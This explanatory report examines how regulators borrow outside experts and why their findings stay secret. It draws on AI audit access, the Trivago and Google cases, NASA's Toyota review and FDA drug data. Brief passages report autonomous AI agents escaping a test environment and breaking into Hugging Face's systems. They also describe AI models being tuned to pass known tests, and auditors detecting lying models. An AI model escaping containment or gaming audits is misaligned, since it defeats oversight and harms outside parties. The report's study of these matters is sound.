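# Confidential Technical Assistance to Regulators of AI and the Cost of Unpublishable Audit Findings

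## How regulators bring in outside experts, and why the findings stay secret

A regulator investigating an AI system may obtain the company's source code, or even the model itself, and still be unable to work out what the system does. It then turns to a borrowed expert, meaning a person or body outside the regulator that analyses the system for it. The expert may be a hired engineer, an academic, a specialist testing organisation or a scientist from another government agency, and usually works under some duty of secrecy. Part of what the expert learns can then become an unpublishable finding, meaning a technical result that its holders are not allowed to release, either in whole or in the part that would let others check it.

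An Australian court case shows that even a specialist can struggle to explain an algorithm. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national consumer regulator, sued the hotel price-comparison website Trivago over the algorithm that chose which offer to show most prominently for each hotel. To explain the algorithm, the ACCC called Victor Bajanov, an analyst at the data firm Quantium. According to the Federal Court of Australia's appeal judgment, Bajanov had source code, written descriptions, and data for three dates in four cities, but at first he lacked some of the weights, the numbers that set how much each factor counts. He could list the factors in an offer's score but could not tell directly which mattered most, so he reverse-engineered the scoring from the data. Neither he nor Trivago's expert, the Harvard computer scientist David Parkes, could analyse how Trivago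 calculated one input, its quality score for booking sites' landing pages, and Trivago called no employee to give evidence.

The two experts testified in closed court because parts of the algorithm were commercially sensitive. Some results still became public, and the legal magazine QLS Proctor reported that the experts agreed a higher-priced offer took the top position in about 66% of listings. The regulator won and announced the outcome in *Trivago to pay $44.7 million in penalties for misleading consumers over hotel room rates*.

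### What an expert can see

How much an expert can find out depends on what access the company gives. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) provides the standard terms for three kinds of access. Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs to a system and study the outputs. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the system's inner workings, including its weights and internal signals, and retrain it. Outside-the-box access gives the auditor information about how the company built and deployed the system, such as source code, training data, documentation and internal test results.

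In these terms, Bajanov began with substantial outside-the-box access but only partial white-box access. Many auditors of AI models have had less. Casper and colleagues warn that black-box results can mislead, because a developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

### Why the skill lies outside government

*Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), notes that regulators' tools and capacities have not kept pace with AI. It cites the policy researcher Alex Engler, who found that many agencies lack both the technical ability to audit algorithms and the legal authority to make companies keep or hand over data, code and models.

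Regulators bring in outside experts partly because civil service salaries struggle to compete for engineers who can examine a model in detail. AI companies want to hire the same people, and some of those companies hope for trillion-dollar valuations. Agencies also need time to recruit and train staff, while the systems under review keep changing. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes, including aviation and nuclear cybersecurity. They describe public bodies as independent but slow to shift resources, and likely to build expertise mainly where an issue has public attention. They roughly estimate that auditing advanced AI could take hundreds of public employees in a jurisdiction the size of the US or the EU.

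Private companies control most of the data and computing power that an audit needs (Tech Policy Press, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far access, data and computing power can substitute for one another. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied each auditor's size, number of queries and depth of access to the model being audited.

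The value of deeper access depended on the task. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access in estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups. Access to the model's hidden layers was decisive in catching a developer who passes off the response to one input as the response to another. The first step into the hidden layers brought most of the benefit in spotting lies by four large language models. The largest of these artificial auditors had only 200,000 parameters, so the experiment helps explain the trade-offs but provides little evidence about the cost of auditing a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.

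### Four ways to borrow an expert

Hiring a contractor, as the ACCC did, is the most direct way to bring in outside expertise. The authority sets the questions (Bajanov's letter of instructions contained nine) and passes on the material it has been able to obtain. Stein and colleagues note that public tendering is inflexible and that what an appointed outsider may see can depend on a security clearance.

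A court can also appoint the experts. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) in the antitrust case over Google's search monopoly established a five-person Technical Committee to monitor whether Google complies. The federal government, a group of states led by Colorado, and Google each choose one member, and a majority of those three chooses the other two. Google pays for the committee. Unless the court approves an exception, members may not work for Google or a competitor from six months before they join until a year after they leave. The committee may interview Google's staff, inspect documents and systems, and study the source code and algorithms, powers that few contractors have.

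*Designing the Technical Committee for the United States v. Google Search Antitrust Remedy* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the committee needs hands-on engineers, because people who have only managed engineers will struggle to test Google's claims about what is feasible. The paper's model is the committee that oversaw Microsoft's antitrust remedy two decades earlier. That committee had a presence in Microsoft's offices and could read source code, question employees and test products.

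Regulators can sometimes find the skills they need elsewhere in government. In March 2010, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), enlisted NASA engineers to help examine Toyota's electronics, according to the US Department of Transportation. The Congressional Research Service's *Unintended Acceleration in Passenger Vehicles* reports that NHTSA had two electrical engineers on staff.

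The remaining route depends on the company's consent. Hersey (2025), writing for the regulatory news service MLex, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind shared models with national testing bodies in the US and UK although no rule required it. Much of this work is pre-deployment evaluation, which tests a model's abilities and safeguards before release. The US body is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had been renamed CAISSI by November 2026.

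A company can withhold anything it provides voluntarily. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

### Where the secrecy comes from

Secrecy in these arrangements has four sources, and different people hold the key to each.

A trade secret is business information that has commercial value because it is secret, and that the law protects from disclosure. The protection has no fixed end, but the owner can give it up at any time, and a judge can order disclosure and decide who sees the information. In the Google case, the court gave the Technical Committee access to the company's algorithms, while the order to share user data with competitors expressly excluded algorithms and ranking signals. An owner can also lose control through inattention.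 When an outside company gives the committee confidential information, the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026) lets Google show it to more of its own people if Google asks and the company does not reply.

Investigative secrecy is the duty to keep the material of an open investigation confidential, to protect the case and the people under investigation. The investigating authority usually decides when to lift it, most often when it files or closes a case. Once a case is in court, the judge decides. Google's committee works under an especially strict version. Its members may not make public statements about its activities, and only a small group of people may see its reports unless the case's protective order or a further court order allows wider disclosure.

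A confidentiality agreement with a company binds the evaluator who signs it. The two parties can agree to relax its terms, but in practice this depends on the company's consent. Reuters, in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* (2026), reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. Both companies had publicly endorsed editorial independence for evaluators only weeks before. One of Reuters' sources explained that what a lab regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk.

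One inquiry shows how restrictive such terms can be. It followed an incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only external investigation was carried out by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven pre-agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report before its release.

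Governments classify information to protect national security, restricting it to people with clearance. Only the government can decide when to lift the restriction, even if the company agrees to publication. Officials can also simply order an agency not to publish. Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they implemented a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which drew on the *Wall Street Journal*.

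These layers can overlap. A trade secret stays protected after an investigation ends, which is why the Trivago experts testified behind closed doors even at trial.

### The case for secrecy

The most practical argument for secrecy is that it gives auditors deeper access. Companies resist sharing material they fear will leak, and the fear has some basis. Goyal and colleagues point out that outsiders can use even ordinary query access to reverse-engineer features of a model, extract its training data or train a copy on its outputs. A serious audit requires much more than query access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for access to internal risk assessments, incident reports, meeting notes and decision logs, along with secure channels and legal safeguards. Under the Google judgment, the committee likewise sees the source code subject to a confidentiality agreement.

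Secrecy may also make people more candid. In May 2026 Judge Amit Mehta, who oversees the Google remedy, chose the narrower option for Google's access to confidential material the committee held from outside companies, partly because automatic access risked deterring those companies from full disclosure. He was concerned with third parties who volunteer information about a powerful firm, so his argument applies less well to an audited company, particularly one under a court order. It applies best to voluntary testing, where a company that regrets its openness can stop.

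Some findings would help attackers. A test that gets a model to assist with a cyberattack or a biological weapon also shows others how to get that help, and Stein and colleagues count such results among the most sensitive an auditor can produce. They also mention that published test results could end up in the training data of later models, which would make the tests less useful.

The last reason for secrecy is fairness to a firm that nobody has yet found at fault, since early technical findings are often incomplete. Bajanov wrote his first report in May 2019 without all the weights, and Parkes answered it two months later, mainly disputing the relative importance of the factors. If the ACCC had published the first report before Trivago replied, readers would have seen only one side of the technical dispute.

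### Who may lose when a finding stays secret

A finding's spillover value is its worth to everyone other than the authority that commissioned it. Four groups could lose some of that value.

When audit findings stay secret, researchers cannot check the work or build on it. Even a published conclusion may be of little use to them without the method. Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditors had. For example, "the model passed" means something different if the auditor could inspect the model's internals than if the auditor could only send it questions.

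Other regulators may have to repeat the analysis or do without it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (August 2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details of the US government's framework for evaluating advanced models. That left US allies, policymakers and researchers to guess what the framework contained.

Secrecy can harm both the audited firm and its rivals. A firm cannot easily contest evidence it has not seen. Google argued that it would be denied due process unless it received everything from third parties that the committee had considered. Mehta disagreed and limited Google to material that the committee had relied on for the important parts of a recommendation, with a right to request more. Rivals may have the same fault as the audited firm and never hear of it, and they may not know the rules. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is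 keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported critics' fear that the unpublished US framework could quietly determine which companies get a head start.

The public loses information about products it uses and the means to judge whether officials acted sensibly on what they knew. Semafor reported that organisations from both left and right made the second point when they asked the administration to release its framework.

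### Degrees of disclosure

How much each group loses depends on how much the holders of the findings withhold. Under full secrecy, only the authority, the expert and perhaps the company know the result, and outsiders may not know that a test took place.

A summary gives the conclusion without the evidence, as in the Trivago appeal judgment, for example. The ACCC had counted how often visitors clicked on the top offer and how often they opened the full list and chose from there. The figures were in a confidential annexure, and the judges disclosed only that clicks on the top offer were much more frequent, so readers cannot check the size of the difference.

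Delayed release means withholding a finding until the reason for secrecy has passed, for instance until a company has repaired a flaw or a case has closed. If the full result is then published, outsiders can test it, but they can't act on it during the delay.

When officials share a finding with each other, it spreads only within government. Google's Technical Committee reports to the plaintiffs every three months for its first three years, and the plaintiffs include the federal government and 49 states. A competition official in Brussels, or in Alabama, the one state that did not sue, could see these reports only if the protective order or the judge allowed it.

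## NASA's examination of Toyota's engine software

NASA engineers examined the secret code of the 2005 Toyota Camry's engine software for the road safety regulator NHTSA, and outside experts for people suing Toyota examined it afterwards. The software contains no AI, but the case is relevant here because the two teams reached different conclusions about the same code, and enough of their work later became public to compare them.

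From the 2002 model year, the Camry had no mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the throttle, the valve that controls how much air reaches the engine. Sensors measured the pedal's position, software calculated how far to open the throttle, and a motor moved it. Some drivers reported unintended acceleration. NHTSA had already blamed sticking pedals and pedals trapped by floor mats, but it had not determined whether the electronics could also be at fault. Congress asked for a study of that question, according to Quality Digest.

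In NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011), the engineers began with the 426,911 complaints that NHTSA had received about all makes of car from 2000 to 2010. Of these, 9,698 described unintended acceleration, including 3,054 in Toyotas. The team concentrated on the four-cylinder 2005 Camry, which had a consistently high rate of reports.

### Four months in Toyota's rooms

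NASA described its access to Toyota's design, engineers and source code as "unrestricted", but it could use that access only in rooms that Toyota controlled. *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation*, the software appendix to NASA's main report, describes the arrangement. NASA's engineers worked on the seventh floor of a Toyota building in Torrance, California, and from June 2010 also in a law firm's San Jose offices. They agreed not to take source code or design documents away. Toyota supplied the computers, so NASA encrypted the analysis tools it ran on them.

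In those rooms, Toyota cooperated closely. The two sides held four scheduled meetings a day, and in the evening Toyota's staff sent NASA's new questions to Japan, where engineers could work on them overnight. NASA made more than 100 formal requests. Toyota flew in specialists on the throttle, cruise control, transmission and brakes, and most stayed for a week or two. The comments in the code were in Japanese, so the team relied on an interpreter and translation software.

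The team had from mid-April to mid-August 2010 to examine more than 280,000 lines of code. Toyota withheld the exact design of its processor as a trade secret, even from the team, so NASA had to assume a similar chip in the tool it used to calculate how long each piece of software could take to run. NASA thought the resulting error was unlikely to exceed 20%.

### What NASA tested

The software team began with static analysis, in which a program searches source code for suspicious patterns without running it. The team used several such programs because each tends to catch different mistakes. One of them, Coverity, issued 418 warnings, or about 1.4 per thousand lines. The engineers reviewed the warnings and found nothing that would lead to unintended acceleration.

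They then used model checking, which explores every possible sequence of events in a model of the software and can catch rare errors that ordinary testing misses. They applied it to the parts that read the sensors and drive the throttle motor. All the potential faults they found depended on unrealistic timing delays, and NASA could not link any of them to unintended acceleration. Other engineers built working simulations of the throttle software and checked them against bench equipment and real cars.

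The hardware team tested six cars bought from owners who had complained. It exposed them to radio fields of 100 to 250 volts per metre. Certification tests typically use about 30. Some engines slowed or stalled, but none sped up. In one faulty pedal the team found a tin whisker, a fine metal growth that had formed an electrical short between the two sensor signals. A test car with the same short responded jerkily and could reach full throttle if the driver pressed the pedal slowly, but the throttle closed when the driver released the pedal.

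### What NASA could not rule out

NASA "did not find" Toyota's throttle electronics to be "a likely cause of large throttle openings" of the kind drivers had described. It wrote that, with the tools it had used, "software defects that unilaterally cause a UA [unintended acceleration] were not found". It also warned that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur" and "does not vindicate the system".

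NASA described two ways the electronics could, in theory, open the throttle without leaving a fault code. Two precise electrical failures in the pedal sensors could imitate a real press of the pedal, or the main processor could malfunction in a way that the monitoring system missed. NASA searched the software for a way the second failure could happen and found none.

The software appendix shows that NASA did not complete all its work. One concern was the stack, the memory a program uses to keep track of unfinished operations. If it overflows, it can overwrite other data. Toyota had reserved 4,096 bytes for the stack and calculated a maximum use of 1,688, or 41%. But its tool could not account for recursion, in which a function calls itself directly or through other functions. The throttle software contained recursion in three places, and NASA analysed only one. NASA began building a version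 of the complete program for automated testing only in mid-July, a month before its examination ended, and it listed further tests still to be done on what happens when the engine computer restarts.

Few of these reservations appeared in the public statements of February 8, 2011. Work Truck's *DOT Finds No Electronic Flaws in Toyotas Cause Unintended Acceleration* (2011) quoted an official who said "the verdict is in" and ruled out an electronic cause. Toyota went further and said that its design and testing ruled out any acceleration on the road that the driver had not commanded, although NASA had written that no reasonable amount of testing could prove this.

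### The gaps in the public report

The government published NASA's report with redactions, and the software appendix still has blank passages. These omit the number of tasks (the small programs that share the main processor), most of the account of how the tasks take turns, and part of the discussion of how they might interfere with each other. NASA also disguised the function names in its diagram of the recursion to protect Toyota's intellectual property.

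NHTSA revised the redactions and posted a fuller version on April 15, 2011. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a vehicle safety research firm, still complained that NHTSA had made it "extremely difficult for any independent expert or organization to determine" how the two agencies had reached their conclusions. The firm also commissioned *Consumer Complaints and Warranty Repairs in NASA-NHTSA's Toyota Study of Unintended Acceleration* (2011), in which Quality Control Systems Corp. tried to replicate the statistics on complaints and repairs. Outsiders could not attempt the same with the software analysis because Toyota still held the code.

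### The second reading

A second team got access to the code through the courts. Hundreds of people were suing Toyota in federal court in California, where the company called its source code the "crown jewel" of its intellectual property. Claims Journal (2010) reported that at a hearing in June 2010, Judge James Selna let the plaintiffs use former employees of other carmakers as experts but generally excluded current ones, who "by definition have divided loyalties". He also agreed to a separate, stricter order for the code. The two sides agreed on its terms in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Case Protective Order* (2011), which is itself public only in redacted form.

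The plaintiffs' lawyers hired Michael Barr, an engineer who specialises in embedded software (software built into machines). In *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration*, Barr (2013) wrote that he had led seven engineers in a review of the code that began in January 2012. They worked under confidentiality agreements in a secure room in Maryland for about 18 months, compared with four months for NASA's software study.

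Barr's report was 800 pages long. According to EE Times (2013), several lawyers held the full text, and a redacted version went into the federal court file on April 12, 2013. Toyota tried to have the report thrown out. It argued that the plaintiffs were improperly introducing a new theory of the defect, according to *Toyota Attacks Alleged Evidence of Accelerator Software Bug* (Bronstad, 2013). The plaintiffs' lawyer answered that Barr was only adding to earlier testimony.

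The findings were aired publicly mainly in *Bookout v. Toyota*, in an Oklahoma state court in October 2013. Jean Bookout had been driving a 2005 Camry that left two long skid marks on an off-ramp before it crashed. She spent five months recovering, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died.

*2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the slides for Barr's testimony, filled one of the gaps in NASA's appendix by reporting that the software ran 24 tasks. One of them, which the slides call only Task X, calculated how far to open the throttle and contained all five of the fail-safe modes that NASA had counted among the car's defences. If Task X stopped, the driver lost control of the throttle and the fail-safes stopped too, while another task kept powering the throttle motor.

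Barr then explained that a single corrupted bit in the operating system's memory could stop a task, including Task X, and that the software kept no backup copy of that data or of the throttle command. The watchdog, a timer meant to restart the computer when software fails, could not detect the failure of most individual tasks. In a vehicle test with the cruise control set at 68 miles per hour, the car accelerated past 90 after Task X stopped, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds. If the driver was already braking, even lightly, when the task stopped, the acceleration ended only after they took their foot completely off the brake.

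A jury returned a verdict against Toyota on October 24 (Dunn, 2013, *Toyota's killer firmware*). It found that the company had acted with "reckless disregard" and awarded $3 million (Safety Research & Strategies, 2013). Toyota settled within hours, before the jurors could decide on punitive damages.

### Did secrecy protect a weaker analysis?

If Barr is right, NASA worked from wrong information on several points. Barr testified that Toyota had told NASA the main processor's memory had hardware to detect and correct errors, when it had none. He put stack use at 94% before counting recursion, higher than Toyota's figure, because Toyota had left out about 350 functions and some of the operating system's stack use. He added that NASA never received the source code for the monitor chip, a second processor that checks the main one. Toyota did not have that code either, because a supplier had written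 it.

NASA's report supports part of this account. It lists error correction among the car's protections and gives Toyota's figure of 1,688 bytes for the stack. It does not establish who was right about the car, and Barr was a paid witness for one side, so his statement that Toyota's expert had not rebutted him on these subjects calls for some caution. Still, error correction and spare stack space were reasons to think that memory corruption, the centre of Barr's case, was unlikely.

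Both mistaken claims appear in NASA's public report, where any engineer could read them, so the redactions did not necessarily hide the mistakes. Checking the claims required the source code and details of the processor, which Toyota kept. Even a report with no redactions would probably have left the errors in place, because finding them required someone to read the code again.

Secrecy prolonged the errors but did not cause most of the weakness in NASA's review. NASA had four months, and it said openly which work it had not finished. Without secrecy, an engineer at a university or another carmaker might have recalculated the software's stack usage within weeks of February 2011. Instead, a jury heard the corrected figures in open court 32 months later, and only because injured people had sued and their lawyers could pay for a long review.

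### A possible cause or the actual one?

The trial did not establish exactly what had happened in Bookout's car. Barr told the jury that he could not identify the specific defect "with 100% certainty". The engine computer kept no record of such failures, and restarting the car removed any trace. NASA had noted the same lack of records and never found a Toyota that produced a large throttle opening naturally and repeatedly.

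Partly by elimination, Barr concluded that Task X had more likely than not died undetected, which meets the standard of proof in a civil trial. Inspectors had found no mechanical fault, photographs showed no floor mat trapping the pedal, and a witness described an alert driver using the brakes. Another expert calculated that the car should have stopped sooner if the throttle had been closed. The skid marks may have mattered as much as the software evidence. Graham Esdale, one of Bookout's lawyers, told Safety Research & Strategies that Toyota "just couldn't explain those away".

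An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) argued that the jury had reached an "apparently incorrect conclusion" because the technical arguments sounded convincing but did not stand up to scrutiny. Barr's full evidence is sealed, and the article drew on the material available to the public, his testimony and slides. By the time it was published, several carmakers had hired its author's company under confidentiality agreements that prevented any description of the work.

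The second reading of the trial is mostly right. The experts showed that if one software task stopped, the driver could lose control of the throttle. Nobody showed that a task had stopped in Bookout's car, so the jury had to infer it. The verdict is also more compatible with NASA's main conclusion than it seems. NASA examined whether electronics were a likely cause of the complaints as a whole, which it put at roughly one a year for every 100,000 vehicles, while the jury considered a single crash. A rare software failure could have caused that crash even if most of the other drivers who complained had pressed the wrong pedal.

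### What reached other carmakers and regulators

NASA published general lessons that rival carmakers could learn from. It observed that a brake which overrides the throttle gives broad protection against electronic, mechanical and software faults. It also noted that a failing throttle system lit only a general engine warning, while a failing brake system had its own red light. The US Department of Transportation planned to propose rules requiring brake overrides and event data recorders in all passenger vehicles.

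The trial added more specific warnings. The court's transcripts became public, including the District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings* (2013), from the day Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University professor and another of the plaintiffs' experts, testified. EE Times used the trial record to reconstruct the defects for engineers. *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* (Koopman, 2014) compiled the problems that NASA and the later experts had found, in slides that anyone may copy and reuse. An engineer at another company could learn from this material that it is dangerous to put the throttle control and its fail-safes in one task.

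The same engineer could not examine Toyota's code line by line to see how it had gone wrong, or run Barr's analysis on it. Judge Selna had generally barred rivals' current employees from serving as the plaintiffs' experts. A foreign regulator that doubted NASA's result would also have needed Toyota to grant it access. Official accounts built on NASA's earlier examination. The National Academies reviewed NHTSA's work on unintended acceleration and described how the agency had drawn conclusions from NASA's study.

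Access to one company's code also did not give anyone access to another's. When drivers sued Ford over unintended acceleration, Ford asked the court to prohibit any disclosure of its throttle software. In *Johnson et al v. Ford Motor Company* (2015), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia refused and ordered Ford to produce the code under a special protective order. The two sides could not agree on the order's terms and had to argue them at a hearing. The plaintiffs' expert was Nigel Jones, an engineer at Barr's firm.

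## Drug review: secret trial data and what its release showed

Drug companies submit trial results to regulators every time they want to sell a new medicine, whereas Toyota opened its code to NASA for a single investigation. For decades, regulators kept much of this trial data confidential. Some of the files have since become public, so researchers could measure how far the public record had differed from what regulators had received.

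In the US, a company must register every trial it intends to use in support of a drug application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before anyone knows the result. The trial's protocol must specify in advance how outcomes will be measured and analyzed. The company later submits the results with the raw data, and FDA statisticians run their own analyses. The company therefore cannot drop a failed trial from the FDA's record or switch to a more flattering outcome afterwards. Doctors and researchers have relied mostly on medical journals, where a company could do both.

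### Who may see a drug application

The FDA can also ask an advisory committee of outside specialists for a nonbinding vote on whether a drug's benefits justify its risks. The members serve as "special government employees", which lets the FDA show them confidential data and makes them subject to federal rules on secrecy and conflicts of interest. A member with a financial stake in the outcome needs a waiver to take part, and the FDA publishes the waivers it grants. The members work mainly from briefing documents, so they see less than the agency's own reviewers. They usually debate and vote in public, although the FDA can close part of a meeting to protect trade secrets. The members of Google's Technical Committee, by contrast, may not speak publicly about their work.

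*Toward Greater Transparency at FDA* (2026), from the consumer group Center for Science in the Public Interest, describes the rules that keep drug applications secret. Two regulations bar the FDA from releasing information about a company's application to test an experimental drug or to sell a drug, unless the company has already released it. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Before approval, the FDA cannot confirm that an application exists unless its existence is already public, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *FDA's Evolving Complete Response Letter Disclosure Practices* (2025).

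Once the FDA approves a drug, it releases much of its reviewers' analysis. If it cannot approve a drug, it sends the company a complete response letter (CRL) explaining why. Until 2025, if the drug never reached the market, the company alone decided whether to make that letter public.

### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

The psychiatrist Erick Turner had reviewed drugs for the FDA. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) used the agency's reviews of 12 antidepressants it approved between 1987 and 2004. Reviews of the four newest were on the FDA's website. For the other eight, the team borrowed paper copies from colleagues who had obtained them through the Freedom of Information Act. The reviews covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients.

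The team then looked for a journal article on each trial. It searched databases and the reference lists of review articles, contacted the manufacturer, and finally sent a certified letter with a deadline. If it still found no article, it counted the trial as unpublished.

The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, meaning the drug had beaten a placebo on the main outcome chosen in advance. It had judged 24 negative and the other 12 questionable, for example because the drug had failed on the main outcome but succeeded on several secondary ones.

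| FDA's judgement | Trials | Article agreed with FDA | Article presented trial as positive against FDA's judgement | No article found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| All | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

The published articles covered 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) appeared positive. The success rate in the FDA's files was 51%. The 23 trials missing from the articles made up 31% of the total and had enrolled 3,449 people.

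In the trials behind the 11 articles that contradicted the FDA, the drug had shown no significant benefit on the outcome the company had chosen in advance. The articles presented a different, favourable result as if it had been the main one. Nine left out the failed outcome, and two gave it less prominence.

To compare the size of the drugs' benefits, Turner and colleagues used a measure called Hedges's *g*. It is the difference between the average results of the drug and placebo groups, divided by the standard deviation, which describes how widely patients' results vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Many reports omitted the averages or standard deviations, so the team worked backwards from each trial's P value and number of patients to the *t* statistic, the difference between the groups relative to its uncertainty. It then calculated

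*g* = *t* × √(1/*n*<sub>drug</sub> + 1/*n*<sub>placebo</sub>),

where the two *n*'s are the numbers of patients in each group, and applied a small correction for sample size.

Across all 12 drugs, the effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, an increase of 32%. The FDA's figures for the published trials alone averaged 0.37. So a little over half of the inflation (0.31 to 0.37) came from the missing trials, and the rest came from how the journals reported the trials they published.

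### One drug worked through

For example, the effect size of sertraline, which Pfizer sold as Zoloft, was 0.26 in the FDA's data and 0.42 in the journals. Turner and colleagues calculated the increase as 64%, using unrounded figures. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, a later reanalysis of the same data, 60% of sertraline's trials had no published results.

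Most of the overestimate for sertraline came from differences between the FDA's and the journals' accounts of the same trials. In the FDA's data, the drug's effect was 0.30 in published trials and 0.18 in unpublished ones, so leaving out the unpublished trials raised the overall figure only from 0.26 to 0.30. The journals' accounts of the published trials raised it to 0.42. Someone who adjusted only for the missing trials would still have overestimated the drug's effect.

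Turner and colleagues warned that such errors would lead researchers to make later trials too small. By the usual formula, a trial needs about 15.7/*g*² patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect. A researcher planning a sertraline trial from the journals' figure would have recruited about 89 patients per group, but would have needed about 232 by the FDA's figure. If the FDA's figure was right, the smaller trial would have had only about a 40% chance of finding that the drug worked.

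Each of the 12 drugs beat placebo when Turner and colleagues combined its trials, so the results do not mean that antidepressants were useless. The team left out articles that covered several trials, so some of the trials it counted as unpublished had appeared in pooled form. It also could not tell whether authors, companies or journal editors were responsible for the missing results.

The FDA had already released all of the reviews in the study, either online or to people who requested them. Turner and colleagues therefore measured the gap that remained when the better record was available but hard to find, and most doctors read something else. They did not measure the effect of legal secrecy alone. For drugs that the FDA had rejected, there was usually no file to request.

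Later work suggests that the gap has narrowed but not closed. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases* added 31 trials of newer antidepressants to the original 74. Companies had published all but one of the 53 positive trials and 25 of the 52 negative or questionable ones. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) examined the newer drugs separately. Journals had reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones in agreement with the FDA. They had done so for 3 of the 36 older trials that were not positive.

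### What companies left out about rejections

A company whose drug fails has investors as an audience, as well as doctors. Peter Lurie and five colleagues at the FDA, who had access to the agency's confidential rejection letters, compared them with the companies' press releases in *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (2015). They examined all 61 applications that first received a complete response letter between August 2008 and June 2013, and split the letters into 687 separate statements about the drugs' shortcomings.

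The press releases matched only 93 of those statements, or 14%. Companies issued no press release for 11 of the letters, and the press releases for another 13 matched nothing in the letter. So in 24 of the 61 cases, nobody could have learned any of the FDA's reasons from a company announcement.

The companies also omitted serious problems. In nearly half of the letters, the FDA raised problems with both safety and effectiveness, but the press releases included only 15% of its statements on safety and 16% of those on effectiveness. The FDA called for a new trial in 32 letters, and 19 companies disclosed this. In seven letters, it reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, which only one company mentioned.

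Companies disclosed even less about applications that the FDA considered too deficient to review. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, found that applicants had disclosed 16 of 103 such refusals and 5% of the reasons.

FDA staff made the comparisons in both studies because nobody else could read the letters. Lurie and colleagues could publish totals, which were enough to prove a general problem, but not the letters themselves. Their paper was therefore of little help to anyone concerned about a particular drug. A patient in a trial of one of the seven drugs with higher death rates, for example, could not find out from it which drugs they were.

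### Europe and Canada open their files

European regulators disclosed more than the FDA, and did so earlier. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) had to publish its reasons for refusing a drug, while the FDA kept its own confidential (Clinical Research News, *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA*, 2015). Under a policy that took effect in 2015, the EMA also began to publish companies' clinical reports, which describe the methods and results of their trials and often run to thousands of pages. The policy covers refused and withdrawn applications as well as approved drugs.

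The company proposes redactions and the EMA decides whether to accept them. The redactions cover patients' names and other identifying details, as well as information that the EMA accepts as commercially confidential. The EMA reported that in the first year it published about 1.3 million pages and redacted commercial information on roughly 0.01% of them. This suggests that a document a company regards as entirely secret may contain very little that needs protection.

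Publication took a lot of work and was easy to interrupt. The EMA suspended most of it in 2018 while preparing to move from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit. It made an exception for COVID-19 products and restarted the wider programme in 2023. It has not carried out its original plan to release data on individual patients.

Canada changed its rules after a dispute over a confidentiality agreement, the same kind of condition that binds a borrowed expert. The researcher Peter Doshi asked Health Canada for unpublished trial data on human papillomavirus vaccines and flu drugs but refused to sign the agreement. In 2018 the Federal Court held that the department had been unreasonable to insist on it. Regulations introduced in 2019 ended confidentiality for most clinical information in a drug application once Health Canada had made its final decision.

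The Canadian reform gave the public more access to trial data than to the regulator's reasoning. *New drug submissions in Canada* examined applications for 272 new drugs from December 2015 to the end of 2022. In 11 cases, the company withdrew its application after Health Canada found deficiencies that would have prevented approval, and the department generally gave few or no details about those deficiencies.

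### The FDA publishes its rejection letters

The US did the opposite, releasing the regulator's reasons while leaving most of the trial data closed. An FDA task force had proposed publishing rejection letters in 2010. Companies replied that this would be illegal without each company's permission (Gaffney, 2015, *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency When Drugs are Rejected*), and the agency did not act. Scott Gottlieb, a later FDA commissioner, supported publication at his confirmation hearing but then decided against it. Gottlieb later wrote, "Issue for us was never industry objections; it was FDA resources," in a post that Josh Morrison of the advocacy group 1Day Sooner quoted in *An Incomplete Response*, published in Life Science Leader.

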